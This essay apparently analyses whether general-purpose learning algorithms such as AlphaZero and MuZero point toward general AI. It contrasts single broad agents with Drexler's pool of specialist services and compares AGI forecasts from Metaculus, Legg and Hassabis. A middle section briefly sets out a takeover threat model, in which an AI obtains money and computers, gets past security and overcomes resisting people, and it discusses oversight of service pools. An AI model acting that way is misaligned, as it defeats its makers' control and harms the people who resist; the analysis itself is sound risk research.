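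But language models got their breadth from human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero was trained without. Another reader had argued in 2017 that most of what people know comes from other people, and that a general AI would have to learn it the same way. No single laboratory has moved far ahead of the others so far, either. Kokotajlo judged that GPT-3 was a year or two ahead of its rivals, and the models in Game Arena now come from four competing companies.

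### Three premises, three kinds of evidence

The premise that one method works in several domains was still open to doubt in October 2017. One reader of Yudkowsky's post expected AlphaGo Zero's method to work on chess with almost no changes. Another disagreed, because counting the pieces gives a quick and fairly good estimate of who is ahead in chess. That reader argued that a program that searches fast might therefore beat one that takes time to run a network, and that the best chess program might not use a network at all.

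After AlphaZero beat Stockfish, one doubter estimated the effect of AlphaZero's greater processing power. It had about 5,000 times as much as Stockfish, or about 12 doublings. If each doubling is worth 20 Elo points, the same power would have made Stockfish about 240 points stronger, enough to explain the result. The estimate is crude because the two programs ran on different kinds of chip. Even if it is right, it concerns only how efficiently AlphaZero used its hardware. The same method also learned shogi and Go, so it is general across board games of this kind. With MuZero's second set of settings, that generality extends to most Atari games.

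The premise that these domains are representative is much weaker. The reader who had been right about chess said Go was suitable because its rules are exact, nothing is random or hidden, every legal move is known, and there is a clear winner. He asked whether the program could learn Texas hold'em through self-play without becoming exploitable. Schmid and colleagues later showed that a program could, but they had to replace AlphaZero's search.

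Estimates of how general MuZero's algorithm is depend heavily on the choice of tasks. MuZero matched the human tester in 51 of 57 Atari games. If those games were a random sample of everything people do, a standard estimate (which adds one success and one failure to the record) would give it a 52/59, or 88%, chance of matching a human at the next task. But suppose only a fifth of human tasks resemble games in having an exact score and unlimited simulated practice. The sample then provides no evidence about the other four-fifths, and the algorithm could match humans on anything from about 18% of all tasks (88% of a fifth) to about 98% (that 18% plus the other four-fifths).

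The AlphaZero and MuZero experiments didn't test whether success on separate tasks leads to one broad agent. Researchers could try to get such an agent by training one network on everything, copying many specialists into one network (as they did for Gato and Newt), or building an agent that trains specialists when it needs them. Each of these is a further project that takes resources and could fail, and a forecast that relies on one of them should estimate how long it will take. The failure of the inference from separate successes to one broad agent doesn't show that general AI is far away, because AI can become broad by a different route.

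### Drexler's world of specialists

General AI may not need one broad agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that common definitions of superintelligence confuse learning with competence. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. An expert who could no longer form lasting memories would still be an expert. People normally have both abilities, but AI developers routinely separate them by using a learning algorithm to train a system that doesn't contain that algorithm. AlphaZero's chess network, for example, plays without learning from the game.

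Drexler defined general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. In his model, a pool of AI services provides this ability together, and no single service has to be able to do everything. If a company wanted a new kind of AI system, one service would discuss the company's needs and propose products. Others would design the system, build it, look for security flaws and test it before release. The finished product would do its own job and would not need to be able to build other products. Developers could later use the combined experience of many copies to train an improved version and release it as an upgrade.

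Drexler's forecast is a form of algorithmic generality in which each new task still requires a new specialist system, but AI services do most of the work human engineers would have done to build it. He expected services such as translation, theorem proving and aircraft design to remain largely separate systems, because engineers have long built complex software by dividing it into parts. He still expected high-level services to call on lower-level ones.

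Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, read the model as predicting poor returns from building task-general systems, but not from building general components. An AI with a broad understanding of the world would be a wasteful choice for someone who only wanted it to perform surgery. But Google Translate improved by replacing hand-built grammatical analysis with a general kind of neural network, although it still only translated.

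AlphaZero fits this pattern well because it is a general component that yields specialised products. Shah thought Drexler's model was compatible with both AlphaGo Zero and very fast progress, although it predicted AlphaGo Zero less strongly than Yudkowsky's view did. If so, the program's success is weak evidence about whether future AI will consist of one broad agent or many specialists.

Language models fit Drexler's services model less well. In 2023, he wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He had also argued that one general agent would be harder to build than a set of services. He wrote that language models undercut this argument significantly, though not decisively, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed.

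He still thought that focused systems are often cheaper and more reliable, and added that general models make them easier to produce, because a developer can adapt a broad model to a narrow job. This seems a fair account of how people use AI now, but it means no longer expecting separate services to need separately built systems.

### Only narrow experts?

AlphaZero, the most celebrated learning algorithm of its time, needed a new network for every game. Sceptics can argue from this that AI of this kind may yield only narrow experts, and that general AI is therefore a long way off. Their conclusion holds only if developers go on training one network per task, which they have not done.

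OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that leads in computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity and science. Robotics is a more specific test, since one might expect it to require a specialist. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, describes trials in which Anthropic's general-purpose Claude models had to make a four-legged robot carry out a set of tasks. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do them at all, and people working with the model took 181 minutes. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 working alone did all but one in under ten minutes. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, credits the improvement to scaling up the general model. The company was testing its own products on one set of tasks, but the result is still evidence that broad models can become useful for specialised work.

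Goldfeder and colleagues' case for specialisation survives such results better, because it concerns which systems perform best rather than which are possible.

Some more recent sceptics accept that AI systems can do many things but doubt their ability to learn. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* includes continual learning, data efficiency and generalisation among the unsolved problems, and asserts that language models have made no progress on any problem it lists. An agent that can do many things only because its training covered them is weak in these three areas.

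However, "no progress" is too strong. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results on unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, where the player has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what the goal is, and then plan. People can solve all of these games. GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9%, and on 96% of the levels it used fewer actions than the median person tested. It wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning.

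The result depended heavily on the software around the model. At the same reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has suggested that people may look back on this model as the arrival of AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports objections from independent researchers, who say the model's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation. In these games, ARC Prize's comparison suggests that memory was the main difference. The better software gave the model no knowledge of any particular game, and it seems reasonable to count an agent's memory as part of the agent.

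These games are short, so they are weaker evidence of whether an agent can build up a skill over months. Epoch AI tests somewhat longer learning by letting a model learn from eight playthroughs of one game and then scoring the better of two more. An agent might do well on this test and still forget everything when its memory is cleared, so doubts about continual learning remain the stronger part of the sceptical case.

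### An agent that trains its own experts

The opposite argument starts from the same fact about AlphaZero. If one algorithm can produce an expert for each of many tasks, then, as the reader of Hanson's post had imagined, an agent that can run the algorithm doesn't need the expertise in advance.

An agent that trains specialists has to do more than run the algorithm. It has to recognise when a task is worth training a specialist for, find or write a simulator, choose a score that reflects what the user wants, set up the training, and judge whether the result is good enough. DeepMind's engineers did all of this for AlphaZero. An agent that could do it for any task would already be very broad, so the argument doesn't show that AlphaZero itself was nearly general. The argument is much more persuasive today because language models can write software and might be able to do the work those engineers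 did.

The evidence for this is promising but limited. In McPheeters's test, the StarCraft programs that language models wrote still lost badly to the strongest human-written ones. Training a specialist can also be expensive. AlphaZero's practice games of chess alone took 45,000 chip-hours. If training a specialist costs $50,000 and each use saves $5 compared with the general agent, it pays for itself only after 10,000 uses. For a task that comes up once, the general agent would do better to learn from a few attempts, as GPT-6 Astra did in its unfamiliar games. Where no simulator exists, as with much physical work, the agent may not be able to get enough practice, whatever the budget.

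Broad agents therefore weaken the sceptic's forecast and support the reply to it. They also make the reply less important, because an agent that can already do most tasks, and learn many of the others within an episode, will need to train a separate expert only for unusually demanding work.

### Whether danger requires one broad agent

Whether AI would be safe if it consisted only of specialists depends on the danger. A chess network is harmless however well it plays, but a program that only finds flaws in software can do great damage in the hands of a criminal. Drexler warned that AI services could empower bad actors, enable disruptive applications and make dangerous agents easier to build. He also expected conventional risks, such as misuse and economic disruption, to arrive sooner than people thought.

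Very rapid progress doesn't require one broad agent either. AI research consists of many tasks, such as designing chips, improving training algorithms and building benchmarks, and Drexler argued that none of them requires universal competence. Specialized systems could automate each one, and their products would speed up the next round of research without any single system improving itself.

The danger that Yudkowsky and others fear most, an AI that takes control against its makers' wishes, seems to require breadth. Such an AI would have to obtain money or computers, get past security, deal with people who resist, and coordinate all this in one plan. But the breadth could belong to a system of several parts. An agent that was good only at planning and delegating could use specialist networks for everything else, and dividing the skills this way would hardly make the system easier to stop.

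Shah saw more opportunities for control in a pool of services. People could approve actions with large consequences and monitor what the services send one another, and the pool as a whole would be hard to describe as pursuing a single goal. These protections depend on how people arrange the services, so they could disappear if one agent with long-term aims directed the rest. Drexler wrote in 2023 that, under his model, dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge relatively easily. Risk forecasts should therefore consider what specialized services can do and what coordinates them, as well as the arrival of the first broad agent.

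### What forecasters are asked to predict

Most forecasts of general AI are about a single agent, and some make this an explicit condition. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, requires one "unified" system to pass four tests. It must:

- hold a conversation well enough to win the silver Loebner Prize, a contest based on the Turing test;
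- solve Winograd schemas, sentences in which working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense;
- reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages;
- learn Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play.

To count as unified, the system must be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe its progress during the game. This condition is meant to exclude a bundle of specialists. A program that loaded one AlphaZero network for chess and another for shogi would fail, since neither network can produce language. But a developer could fine-tune one language model on these four tests. The model would use the same parameters for all four and could explain what it was doing, so it might pass while doing little else well. The question tests single-agent generality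 over only four tasks, which is much less than most people mean by general AI.

By February 2026, AI systems had reportedly passed three of the four tests. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a tally by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, who credited the conversation test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas to GPT-3 and the exam to GPT-4. These are three different models, but the Metaculus question requires one system to pass all four tests. A later model could very likely pass all three of these tests, but someone would still have to show that it can also learn the Atari game.

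Montezuma's Revenge, in which MuZero scored zero, is the only one of the four tests that explicitly requires the system to learn something. In the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader who bet against it cited the Atari game and the requirement for a unified system as reasons.

According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the community's estimate for this question was 2050 in early 2020, later moved to October 2042, and about a year after that moved to January 2026. By late October 2025, the estimate had slipped to October 2027. When January 2026 passed, by Mollick's count, the Atari test was still unmet.

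Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) covers only that game and allows less than 30 minutes of learning instead of 100 hours. In November 2025, its estimate was April 2026, almost 18 months before the estimate for the unified system. So forecasters expected the harder learning test to be passed sooner if a specialized system could take it. Only 62 people had answered this question, compared with about 1,700 for the one about the unified system, so the difference in dates may partly reflect who took part.

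Metaculus also has a stronger question. In late October 2025, its estimated date was June 2033, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from October 2028 to June 2045. To meet its criteria, a system must pass a longer and more adversarial conversation test, answer expert questions in many fields, write programs, and assemble a model car from instructions. The question still requires a unified system, and in the wording that Matuschak reproduces, the system must be able to report its progress during the assembly. All these tests concern what the system can do. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the worry that a rigid model, unable to create new capabilities for itself, might pass them.

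Two founders of DeepMind have made forecasts that use different thresholds for general AI. Legg has long put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at about 50%. He defines it as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can. This standard applies to a single agent and is lower than matching the best human experts in every field.

Hassabis sets a higher bar, using AGI to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, as Kanchwala explains in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). He told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* that AGI could arrive by 2028 or perhaps 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026). He has also proposed an "Einstein Test" of whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, as Einstein did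 by 1915. The test requires discovery as well as existing skill, but it covers only physics, so a specialist could pass it without being general in Hassabis's own sense.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Must one agent be broad? | Doing or learning | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, Atari question | An AI that learns one game in under 30 minutes | No | Learning | April 2026 |
| Metaculus, weaker AGI | A unified system that passes four tests | Yes, over four tasks | Three tests of doing, one of learning | October 2027 |
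| Metaculus, stronger AGI | A unified system that can also assemble a model car | Yes | Doing | June 2033 |
| Legg | An agent with typical human thinking abilities | Yes | Mainly doing | About a 50% chance by 2028 |
| Hassabis | Human-level cognition across a broad range | Yes | Both | 2028 or 2029 |

Legg and Hassabis may disagree about the pace of progress despite their similar dates, because an agent could reach typical human ability well before it could rediscover general relativity. The Metaculus estimates are a year older than Hassabis's forecast, and in that year most forecasters proved too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) had underestimated progress most. Leaders of AI companies were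 slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to 18. Applying this rule to Hassabis's forecast of two to three years would give a range of 2028 to 2035, though the rule comes from much shorter forecasts.

### When "can learn" replaces "can do"

The choice between doing and learning can move a forecast by years, in either direction. It depends on how much practice the definition allows.

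Suppose, for illustration, that a broad agent can do 900 of 1,000 listed tasks, and that its developers add 50 a year through further training. It will be able to do all of them in two years. Suppose also that the agent needs a million hours of practice to learn a typical new skill, that a person needs 100, and that better methods cut the agent's requirement tenfold each year. The forecasts are then:

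| Definition of general AI | Years away |
|---|---|
| Can do all 1,000 tasks | 2 |
| Can learn a new skill within a million hours | 0 |
| Can learn a new skill within 10,000 hours | 2 |
| Can learn a new skill as quickly as a person | 4 |

If practice is unlimited, "can learn" is an easier standard to meet than "can do". AlphaZero's algorithm met it for chess, shogi and Go in 2017. This is how an algorithm can look close to general AI even though every agent it produces is narrow. If an agent gets only as much practice as a human, "can learn" can be the harder standard, because the agent may have learned a thousand skills in training and still be slow to learn another.

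ARC Prize uses a demanding definition of AGI, the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Under this definition, having mastered many tasks counts only to the extent that it helps an agent learn new ones. GPT-6 Astra has been as efficient as humans on most levels of some short, unfamiliar games. Forecasting when an agent will be as efficient for every human skill would require similar comparisons on skills that take people months or years to learn, such as a trade or a new field of research.
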